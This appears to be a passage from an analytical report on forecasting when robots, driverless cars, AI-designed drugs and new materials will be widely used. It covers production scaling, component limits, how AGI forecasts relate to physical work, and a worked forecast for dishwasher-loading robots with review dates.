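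Most of these robots don't do the work that forecasts are about. According to Counterpoint's breakdown in 聯合新聞網's *全球機器人上半年出貨飆增三倍 陸企包辦五強* (2026), more than 60% went to shows, research, education and data collection, where a person often steers the robot. Another 19% went to guiding visitors, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. At most about 8,000 of the 22,000 went to guiding, factory or warehouse work, and only about 4,000 of those to factories and warehouses.

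Even those 4,000 aren't all productive. Shipments rose to over 16,000 in the third quarter, but IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places, while factory and warehouse projects were still proofs of concept. One exception is the Chinese company Galbot's pharmacy project, which has moved from a pilot to daily operation. These counts don't measure how many hours robots work without teleoperation, so a forecaster has to estimate the productive share separately.

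### How fast production could grow

The most detailed study of robot production is *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026). They suppose that robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited, then estimate annual output at the end of 2030. They assume that people still run the factories.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Annual output at the end of 2030 |
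|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million as a central estimate |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | No separate estimate |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 150–600 million, from historical comparisons alone |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

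The humanoid trend is the least reliable of these, because it starts from a few hundred machines and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing.

Denain and Rivière looked at how much faster production grew after sudden shocks. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it, a 2.2-fold increase in the yearly growth factor. For Soviet tanks, the increase was about 1.4-fold. They apply this range to robots and get doubling times of 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, wheeled robots and drones. If production of robot arms followed the trend until the end of 2027 and then doubled at those rates, it would reach roughly 3 to 9 million a year by the end of 2030.

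The range leaves out some of their own cases. American synthetic rubber production grew much faster, from almost nothing, while world production of small piloted drones sped up by a factor of only 1.2 after the invasion of Ukraine. Wartime governments could also order car plants to make tanks, which a robot maker can't do, though it might attract more private money.

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière put the fastest realistic time at six to nine months in China, where 10 to 12 is normal, and more than two years in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require around 110 million square feet of factory space, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Those plants would need 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to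 run them.

For the floor space estimate, Denain and Rivière assume that RoboFab, a humanoid factory run by the American company Agility, will go from making 150 to 500 robots a year to 60% of its target of 10,000. At that rate, it would make about as many robots per square foot as car factories make cars. The comparison is sensible, but no humanoid factory Denain and Rivière describe has come close to that density.

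**Components.** The world makes enough cameras, batteries and bearings for far more robots than anyone plans to build. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Denain and Rivière's reference humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year. If robot makers bought all of them, the limit would be

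3 million / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Another type, the cycloidal reducer, gives the same limit. In practice the limit is lower, because other industries need reducers too, and dexterous hands could triple the number per robot. But factories can make reducers without the clean rooms that chips require. Suppliers' current plans would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030, and a rush of investment might raise that to 5 to 15 million.

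The 500,000 limit is about 30 times humanoid output in 2025 and about ten times the 50,000 that Counterpoint expects for 2026. If output then doubles every year, it will reach today's limit about three years later.

### From 64,000 a year to a million at work

Counterpoint's third-quarter figure corresponds to about 64,000 humanoids a year in August 2026. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a million humanoids will be doing paid work without teleoperation. If q is current annual output, T the doubling time in years, L the service life in years, s the share in productive use and N the target, the wait in years is

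T · log₂[ N · ln 2 / (s · q · T · (1 − 2^(−L/T))) ]

The starting case below assumes that output doubles every year, which roughly matches IDC's forecast of more than 750,000 humanoids in 2030. IDC raised that forecast by about 50%, according to 聯合新聞網's *IDC上半年全球人形機器人出貨量近2.5萬台* (2026), and may well change it again. The service lives and productive shares are assumptions.

| Case | Doubling time | Service life | Productive share | A million at work |
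|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 year | 5 years | 50% | Early 2031 |
| Faster growth | 6 months | 5 years | 50% | Spring 2029 |
| Slower growth | 2 years | 5 years | 50% | Early 2034 |
| Robots wear out sooner | 1 year | 2 years | 50% | Mid-2031 |
| Few do productive work | 1 year | 5 years | 10% | Mid-2033 |
| All three setbacks | 2 years | 2 years | 10% | Early 2040 |

A robot's service life has little effect on the time to wide use while output doubles every year, because most robots are then less than two years old. It matters more in slow-growing markets, where much of the output replaces worn-out machines. Halving the share of robots that do productive work always delays wide use by one doubling time.

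Each date must also be consistent with the supply of components. The starting case requires output of about 1.4 million a year in early 2031, which suppliers' current plans would allow. The faster case requires about 2.8 million a year in spring 2029. Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to double reducer output by 2028 if there is no rush of investment, but that would be enough for only about 1 million a year. The 2029 date therefore depends on suppliers expanding much faster, starting very soon.

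The formula also assumes that robots are good enough for the work by the date it gives. If they aren't, the productive share stays near zero however many robots companies sell. A forecaster with a definite capability date should start the build-up there. In Denain and Rivière's scenario, humanoid output is about 200,000 a year when demand jumps at the end of 2027. If output grew steadily to 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030, factories would make 1.9 to 3.1 million robots in those three years. If half of them were working, the number at work would pass a million between mid-2030 and early 2031. That is two and a half to three years after the capability date, and the later end is more likely because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories.

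### Approval, trials and scale-up in other fields

Driverless car companies must get permission and prepare in each place they operate. California gave Waymo a permit to test without a driver in October 2018, but didn't let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. Waymo opened the service there to everyone in June 2024. In Los Angeles, the state approved paid driverless service in March 2024 and Waymo opened it to the public in November. The company still had to map the city and test its cars there, but it already had working software and a safety record to show regulators. A forecast should therefore allow several years for a company's first city and perhaps a year for each later one. It should also assume that the company prepares several cities at once.

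Drug trials take longer and are harder to shorten. BIO, the trade group whose success rates appear above, found that drugs approved between 2011 and 2020 spent an average of 2.3 years in Phase I, 3.6 in Phase II, 3.3 in Phase III and 1.3 under review. A typical drug that enters Phase I in 2027 and succeeds would therefore reach patients in about 2037. Across the industry, 7.9% of drugs that enter Phase I are approved, so ten approvals require about 127 candidates. If AI raises only the Phase I success rate, to 88%, ten approvals would require about 75 candidates, but each drug would take as long to reach patients as it does now.

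Clinical trials can be compressed in an emergency. Pfizer and BioNTech began testing their Covid-19 vaccine in people in April 2020, and the American regulator authorised it that December. The companies overlapped the trial phases and made doses before they had the results. They also had tens of thousands of volunteers, and Covid-19 was so common that a difference between the vaccinated and placebo groups appeared within months. A trial of a treatment that slows a disease over several years can't produce an answer that quickly, whatever software designed the treatment.

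New materials have to become cheap and durable as well as useful. In 2011 the White House's Materials Genome Initiative put the usual time from first research to first use at 10 to 20 years. Perovskite solar cells took about 15 years, from the first report in 2009 to the first commercial shipment of panels combining perovskite with silicon in 2024. With wartime funding, the United States built a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing in four years. Four years is a better guide to the minimum time for a material that chemists already know how to make than for a newly predicted crystal.

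ECMWF's AI weather model, AIFS, took 16 months to go from its first experimental forecasts in October 2023 to operational use in February 2025. ECMWF already had the computers, daily observations and users, so it mainly had to improve the model and compare its forecasts with the actual weather. Other purely digital systems can spread this fast if their users already have a way to receive and check the output.

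### Could AI shorten the wait?

Some researchers expect the number of robots to grow at an increasing rate. In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI would first direct human workers more efficiently, and robots would then build factories and more robots. They estimate that the number of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

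*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses American data on what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how quickly an economy could copy itself if robots did all the work. Today, a company that builds another factory also has to find people to staff it. Without that limit, an economy could put most of its output into more machines, power plants and robots, and each round of investment would make the next one larger. Binder calculates that such an economy could copy itself in about a year, or in 20 months if it reinvested only half of its output. He expects the change to be slow at first, because the economy would start with few robots and too few machine tools, and electricity generation would take about four years to double.

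Robots would have to be cheap for this to work. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), which sets out the same calculation in detail, assumes $30,000 per robot. A robot that replaced labour worth $30 an hour around the clock would earn $720 a day and pay for itself in six weeks, but today's humanoids are far less productive than that.

Energy is one limit on the pace. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026) calculates that, with current technology and factories running at emergency rates, output could double every 7 months on mostly fossil fuels, or every 17 months on solar power. Lightweight panels built to last a year could allow doubling within weeks, but nobody has built such a system, and some of its parts aren't yet in mass production.

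Component shortages could also delay wide use. A reader of part 1 objected that advanced chips could hold everything back, because chip plants are complex and take years to build. The reply was that chips make up a small share of the machinery required and that expanding chip production can make up for longer lead times. This answer is fair over ten years but weaker over three, because plants not already under construction would open too late to help.

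Binder argues that if one country bans the robots, another will build them and grow rich. That may be true of factories, but a taxi company that wants to operate in San Francisco, or a drug company that wants to sell to Americans, still needs approval where its customers are.

Critics also ask who would buy so much output. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. This answers the worry about total demand, but people can buy the output only if they have the income, which depends on who owns the robots.

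*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the most fundamental objection. In its model, production needs many tasks that can't easily replace one another, so the slowest ones limit total output. If machines become enormously productive at 19 tasks out of 20, output still depends on the people doing the twentieth. If automation continues at its historical pace, annual growth in the model reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

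Binder answers that people freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the twentieth, so output could first grow about 20-fold. That works if they can learn the job quickly, but less well if it requires a surgeon or a chip engineer. The larger disagreement is over what AI can do at the start. Binder assumes it can do nearly all human work, while Jones and Tonetti let automation spread task by task. Binder says current systems aren't close to meeting his assumption. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 indicators of explosive growth and found no decisive evidence of it as of July 1.

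Forecasts for dates before the mid-2030s seem safer if they assume ordinary factory construction and component supply, and treat self-expanding production as a separate scenario. An early sign of that scenario would be a steep fall in the human labour needed to make each robot. The plan for RoboFab is for 500 staff to make 10,000 robots a year, which is about 100 hours of work per robot, not counting the people who make the parts.

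## Checking a strategic plan that rests on language-model forecasts

Governments and companies often take the dates in their plans from published forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Few of these forecasts cover physical work, so a planner can't apply their dates directly to robots, medicines or factories.

### What the best-known forecasts measure

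The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts when AI companies will have an "automated coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

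The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a panel of several hundred experts about a much broader milestone. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines the milestone to cover every occupation that is mainly non-physical, but only the non-physical tasks within those occupations.

The forecasting website Metaculus has two AGI questions. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to pass tests of conversation, language puzzles and school mathematics, and to play an old video game. The harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has tougher tests and also requires the system to control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from instructions written for people.

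| Forecast | What has to happen | Physical work | Median in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, automated coder | An AI company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI coders | None | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| FRI, AGI | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | None | 2050 (experts), if it happens before 2100 |
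| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes four digital tests | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes harder digital tests and builds a model car | One demonstration | October 2032 |

Assembling the model car is the only physical task in the table, and a single success is enough to pass. The later Metaculus question also has harder tests of conversation and programming, so the four years between the two dates don't measure how far robots lag.

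FRI's 2050 date is also easy to misread because it is conditional. Its experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, and 2050 is their median only if that happens. This implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. If we interpolate between the dates they gave, AGI becomes more likely than not around 2057.

Some definitions of AGI exclude physical work with a single word, such as "cognitive". FutureSearch, which tracks how researchers change their forecasts, compares those forecasts under a definition limited to "purely cognitive labor". A quick check is to replace "AGI" in the plan with the definition behind the date. If the result is "An AI company will prefer AI to its software engineers in 2028, so we will need half as many warehouse staff in 2029", the plan is missing a step between automating software engineering and automating warehouse work.

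### Direct forecasts of cars, robots and drugs

Some surveys do ask about physical systems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked the Forecasting Research Institute's experts what share of American ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide. The median answer for 2030 was 20%, compared with a baseline of 0.27%. The median for 2027 was 7.3%. That figure comes from the institute's interview with Dan Mayland, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

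Mayland's own forecasts were 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. He doubled the baseline every year from the end of 2024:

0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2% and 0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3%

He thinks the experts expected self-driving cars to spread almost as fast as AI improves. He compares AI capability to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies have to deal with cities and regulators one at a time.

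The experts' 2027 figure of 7.3% looks far too high. FRI estimated 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day, so 7.3% would be about 7 million a week. Waymo reported about 400,000 a week in February 2026. Even Mayland's 2.2% would be about 2.1 million a week. If Waymo kept growing at the rate it did between April 2025 and February 2026, it would have about 6% of trips by the end of 2030. Tesla and others could add to that, but reaching 20% would require much faster growth.

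Forecasts of household robots disagree widely. In October 2025, the median date on Metaculus for a reliable, general household robot was August 2032, with an interquartile range of April 2029 to June 2038. That implies about a 30% chance before 2030. A month later, the chance was 53% on Manifold's prediction market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*. Differences between the two questions' terms could explain part of the gap. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* cites Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots, who expects the necessary technology to take about another decade.

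Forecasts on narrower questions can move quickly without much change in what robots can do reliably. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* is about a robot that costs under $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video. The probability rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026, and one reason forecasters gave was that many robots already cost less than $20,000. A buyer who needs a robot to clean kitchens should give more weight to a question that specifies the job. Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* does specify a job, and it had a median forecast of August 2030, though from only 19 forecasters.

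The experts disagree widely about AI's role in drug discovery. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of sales of newly approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered ones in 2040. A quarter of the panel expected more than half, and another quarter expected less than 10%. A drug counts as AI-discovered only if its discovery probably depended on AI capabilities that arrived after 2022. Zasocitinib would presumably not count, because the physics software behind it is older.

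### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts have recently been too cautious about mathematics and software. In a 2022 tournament, domain experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached it in July 2025. The institute's panel expected AI to score 75% on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, but Epoch AI declared even the benchmark's hardest tier saturated in September 2026. In spring 2026, the panel also forecast the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete 80% of the time. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, and METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

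Forecasts about physical tasks, by contrast, seem to have been too optimistic. The driverless taxi forecast is one example. In another, a panel surveyed in 2020 and 2021 expected that within ten years AI would be able to automate 47% of the time people spend washing dishes. With most of that decade gone, frontier models can barely load a simulated dishwasher. Specialised robots do better, but none has demonstrated that it can wash dishes reliably in unfamiliar homes. A planner therefore can't correct expert forecasts by moving them all earlier or all later.

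Some older forecasts are too vague to score. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences. The median respondent thought AI could feasibly automate 21.5% of paid human tasks in 2018 and 40% in 2023. There is no agreed list of those tasks, so the 2023 forecast is hard to check. People at the conference devoted to human-level AI also gave earlier dates than people at the other two. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this kind of selection among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with question framing and anchoring on numbers respondents have just seen. Asking the same people repeatedly, as the Forecasting Research Institute does, helps to separate real changes of mind from changes in who answered.

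### Workforce plans that move too early or too late

A health ministry that expects AGI in 2028 might cut training places for care assistants in 2027. If robots can't safely lift and wash patients until the late 2030s, the ministry will have created a decade of staff shortages. Countries are already making decisions of this kind. Robotics and Automation News (2025) describes a report by the security company Recorded Future, which finds that China has prioritised "finding a technological solution rather than importing labor". That could work for factories, where robots already do many jobs, and still leave China short of carers. A health ministry would do better to keep training people until robots have passed trials in ordinary wards, and then reduce places gradually.

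The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that technologies that reshaped the world economy, such as domestic electricity and shipping containers, each needed more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale. This history is a useful warning against expecting a whole economy to change quickly, but a poor guide to single tasks, which can change much faster.

The opposite mistake is to treat physical work as safe because robots lag behind chatbots. In a survey that Breakwater Strategy and YouGov shared with Semafor, Americans expected robots to start taking jobs within five years, but not their own. In Semafor's *Americans worry robots will take jobs*, one of the researchers says robotics still feels "a little bit distant". A retraining agency that shared this view might move redundant office workers into warehouse picking, the one handling task that Epoch AI already grades as in production.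 Repair work in cramped spaces would be a safer choice, since robots have barely attempted it. The agency should compare individual tasks, because some physical work is closer to automation than the rest.

### Models below the legal thresholds

Several laws use training compute to identify the most powerful AI models. This works fairly well for language models but misses most biological ones. The largest models in Epoch AI's biology database took about 10^24 operations to train.

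| Rule | Threshold, in operations | Largest biological models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25, for general-purpose models | 10 times below |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | More than 10^26, for foundation models | 100 times below |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | More than 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10 times above |

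Lowering the two compute thresholds still in force wouldn't bring a model that only designs proteins under either rule, however much compute its developer used. The EU rule applies to models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and California's definition also requires generality. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 floating-point operations, but that model must still be general-purpose.

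Suppose a biosecurity agency chooses which developers to inspect from the companies that report models above the legal thresholds. It will visit the large chatbot developers and miss nearly everyone who trains models on viral sequences. It would do better to choose developers by what their models are trained on and what the models do. A low compute limit for all biological models would also catch many harmless tools, such as ones that predict how an enzyme behaves in detergent.

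The EU AI Act regulates AI used as a safety component in machinery regardless of compute, but it exempts systems built exclusively for military purposes. A defence planner therefore can't use the act's lists to monitor autonomous drones.

### Comparing countries field by field

Rankings based on chatbots can misrepresent a country's position in robotics. The World Economic Forum's *Humanoid robots offer both disruption and promise. Here's why* (2025) counts 5,688 Chinese humanoid patents over five years and 1,483 American ones. China accounted for 78% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026. But patents vary greatly in quality, and most of the robots went to shows, research and data collection. American companies such as Physical Intelligence, Generalist and Nvidia have published many of the strongest results on robot policies.

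China may also be following a different route to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a 2025 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), William Hannas and colleagues describe Wuhan as a testing ground for embodied AI, which learns by acting in the real world. They present this as an alternative to relying on ever larger language models. William Marcellino and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argued more broadly that same year that governments should prepare for several possible routes to AGI. Neither group shows that another route will work, but both give good reasons to watch more than chatbot rankings.

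The choice of measure affects policy. A government that looks only at chatbots might rely on restricting exports of advanced chips. Chips constrain robot developers less, because robot models need far less training compute. For robots, the government should also look at who makes gearboxes and motors, and who can collect robot data in factories and homes. The right policy will differ again for driverless cars, where Waymo and Baidu operate on a similar scale.

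### A molecule in the budget

A health service might read that AI has designed a promising drug and include the savings in its budget for 2032. Suppose companies start Phase I trials of 20 such drugs in 2027. At the industry's average success rate and speed, the expected number reaching patients would be about 1.6, in about 2037, with a 19% chance that none would. AI-discovered drugs have had a higher success rate in Phase I, which could raise the expected number to about 2.6 and cut the chance that none reach patients to 6%.

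The service should therefore leave the savings out of its 2032 budget. It could still spend a little on preparing for trials, since hospitals that recruit patients quickly shorten one of the slowest stages.

### The case for starting with language models

The best argument for relying on language-model forecasts is that AI could automate the research that drives every other field. The Forecasting Research Institute devoted a whole survey to this possibility, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, because some experts expect such automation to cause an explosion of capabilities. If they are right, the arrival of the automated coder is the most important date in any plan, including a plan for robots. Progress in language models is also measured more often than progress in other fields, so a change of pace would show up there first.

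Suppose the automated coder arrives in mid-2028 and makes all the computer work in robotics research almost instantaneous. If half of robotics research consists of building and running robots, progress can at most double. The four years to the end of 2030 would then include 1.5 years at the ordinary pace and 2.5 years at up to twice that pace, equivalent to at most 6.5 ordinary years of progress. If only a fifth of the work is physical, progress could be up to five times as fast, and the same period could bring the equivalent of 14 years.

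The earlier projection was that a robot would take 7 to 14 years, without any speed-up, to cut its failures on unpractised tasks from 45% to 1%. If half the work is physical, even instant software research would leave the robot just short of the 1% target by 2030. If only a fifth is physical, instant software research would be enough to reach the target by then, even on the 14-year estimate. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) supports the more cautious assumption that half is physical, because it expects the speed of progress to depend on high-quality training data and on combining large models with simulation and knowledge of the physical world. But better simulation could itself reduce the physical share.

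### The OECD's separate scores for each ability

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), offers a practical way to rate AI abilities separately. It describes four scenarios and scores each on nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. Two of these abilities are physical manipulation, which means handling objects, and robotic intelligence, which means acting independently in a natural environment.

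| Scenario for 2030 | Language | Problem solving | Physical manipulation | Robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, late 2024 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Progress stalls | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Progress slows | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Variant: simple robots | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Progress continues | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Variant: digital-only AI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Progress accelerates | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

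The two variants are the most useful rows for a planner. In "simple robots", general AI slows down but robots learn to do multi-step jobs despite clutter and changing light. In "digital-only AI", software does professional work that would take a person a month, while robots stay roughly where they were in 2024. A retailer could have the same language models under "progress continues" and "digital-only AI" but need very different numbers of shelf stackers.

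Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios. The experts they consulted mostly expected something between "progress slows" and "progress continues", but considered a wide range possible. New evidence can rule out a scenario for one ability but not for another. In "progress stalls", AI can manage software tasks of about four hours in 2030. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already above that in February 2026, even at the lower end of its interval. No comparable evidence has ruled out a score of 2 for physical manipulation.

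The scenarios also include time horizons for a simulated robot arm, which range from 3 minutes if progress stalls to 2 days if it continues. These horizons are much less well supported than the scores, because they extend METR's figures for RLBench, from which METR drew no conclusion about robots.

### Forecasting one task in unfamiliar buildings

Suppose a company that runs office canteens wants to know whether robots will be able to load its dishwashers. It could ask:

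> By 31 December 2030, a robot on general sale will clear a table and load 15 of the building's own items into a dishwasher, in buildings where its developer has never collected data. The robot gets one spoken instruction and 45 minutes, with no remote control or physical help. A run succeeds if nothing breaks and a normal wash cleans every item. The robot must succeed in at least 90 of 100 runs, spread over 50 buildings.

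If failures are independent, the robot must handle each item correctly about 99.3% of the time to complete 90% of runs. WALL-OSS-1.0 failed 45% of unpractised tasks. If that is a rough guide to its failure rate per item, the rate has to halve about six times to reach 0.7%. That would take 8 to 15 years at the pace projected from robot data. With a carry-over of 0.5, halfway between the robotics and software paces, it would take about four years, which is close to the deadline.

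The forecast can therefore be split by whether carry-over is strong, meaning at least 0.5 for grasping and placing objects. If q is the probability of strong carry-over, a the chance of success with it and b the chance without it, then

P(success) = q · a + (1 − q) · b

The inputs here are illustrative. Strong carry-over gets 25%, because general models are still poor at handling dishes. The chance of success is 80% if it occurs and 20% if it doesn't. The 20% allows for a developer that practises this one chore in thousands of other buildings and teaches the robot to notice and correct its mistakes. The result is

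0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.35

or 35%. The table varies each input.

| What changes | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of strong carry-over (25%) | 10% | 26% | 50% | 50% |
| Success with strong carry-over (80%) | 60% | 30% | 95% | 39% |
| Success without it (20%) | 5% | 24% | 40% | 50% |
| All three together | | 11% | | 68% |

Raising the chance of success without strong carry-over by 10 points adds 7.5 points to the result, the largest effect of any input. The same increase adds 6 points when applied to the chance of strong carry-over, and 2.5 when applied to the chance of success with it. A company that spends all its research time on AGI dates would study only the second most important input. It could learn more about the most important one by asking robot makers for test results from buildings they had never visited.

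Interpolating the Metaculus forecast for a general household robot gives about a 38% chance by the end of 2030. This is close to 35% mostly by luck, because the Metaculus robot has to do many more chores. Still, it suggests that the illustrative inputs aren't wildly out of line with other people's views.

### Warning signs and review dates

Suppose the canteen company is signing a staffing contract that runs to 2033. For $400,000, it can add the right to leave at the end of 2030, which would save it $1 million if the robot is ready. The clause is worth buying if the probability that the robot will be ready exceeds 400,000 / 1,000,000, or 40%. At 35%, the company shouldn't buy it yet.

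Now suppose that by June 2027 a general model can load most of the dishes in a simulated kitchen. Say this has a 60% chance of happening if carry-over is going to be strong and a 15% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, seeing it raises the probability of strong carry-over to

(0.25 × 0.60) / (0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.15) ≈ 57%

If the model can do it by then, the overall forecast rises to 54%, and the company should buy the clause. If it can't, the forecast falls to 28%. If the price stays the same until the review, being able to wait for this evidence is worth about $37,500 to the company on average.

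The company should decide before each review what sign to look for and what to do if it appears, so that it doesn't reinterpret the evidence to suit its existing plan.

| Review date | Warning sign | Decision it would change |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | A general model loads most dishes in simulation, with the control software unchanged | Buy the right to leave the staffing contract |
| December 2027 | An outside tester finds over 90% success in 50 buildings new to the developer | Start a paid pilot in ten canteens |
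| June 2028 | AI companies automate most of their coding, but a new robot skill takes as much robot data as in 2026 | Cancel plans that depend on strong carry-over |
| December 2028 | Robots work in the pilot, but makers can't promise delivery before 2032 | Keep recruiting kitchen staff and postpone refits |
| June 2029 | Pilot records show frequent remote control | Compare the robot's cost with wages again, including the operators |

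The June 2028 review is the most direct test of the defence of language-model forecasts. If automated coding has arrived without making robots easier to teach, the company should lower its estimate of the chance of strong carry-over, even if every chatbot forecast in its plan has come true. Lowering that estimate to 10% would reduce the overall forecast to 26%.
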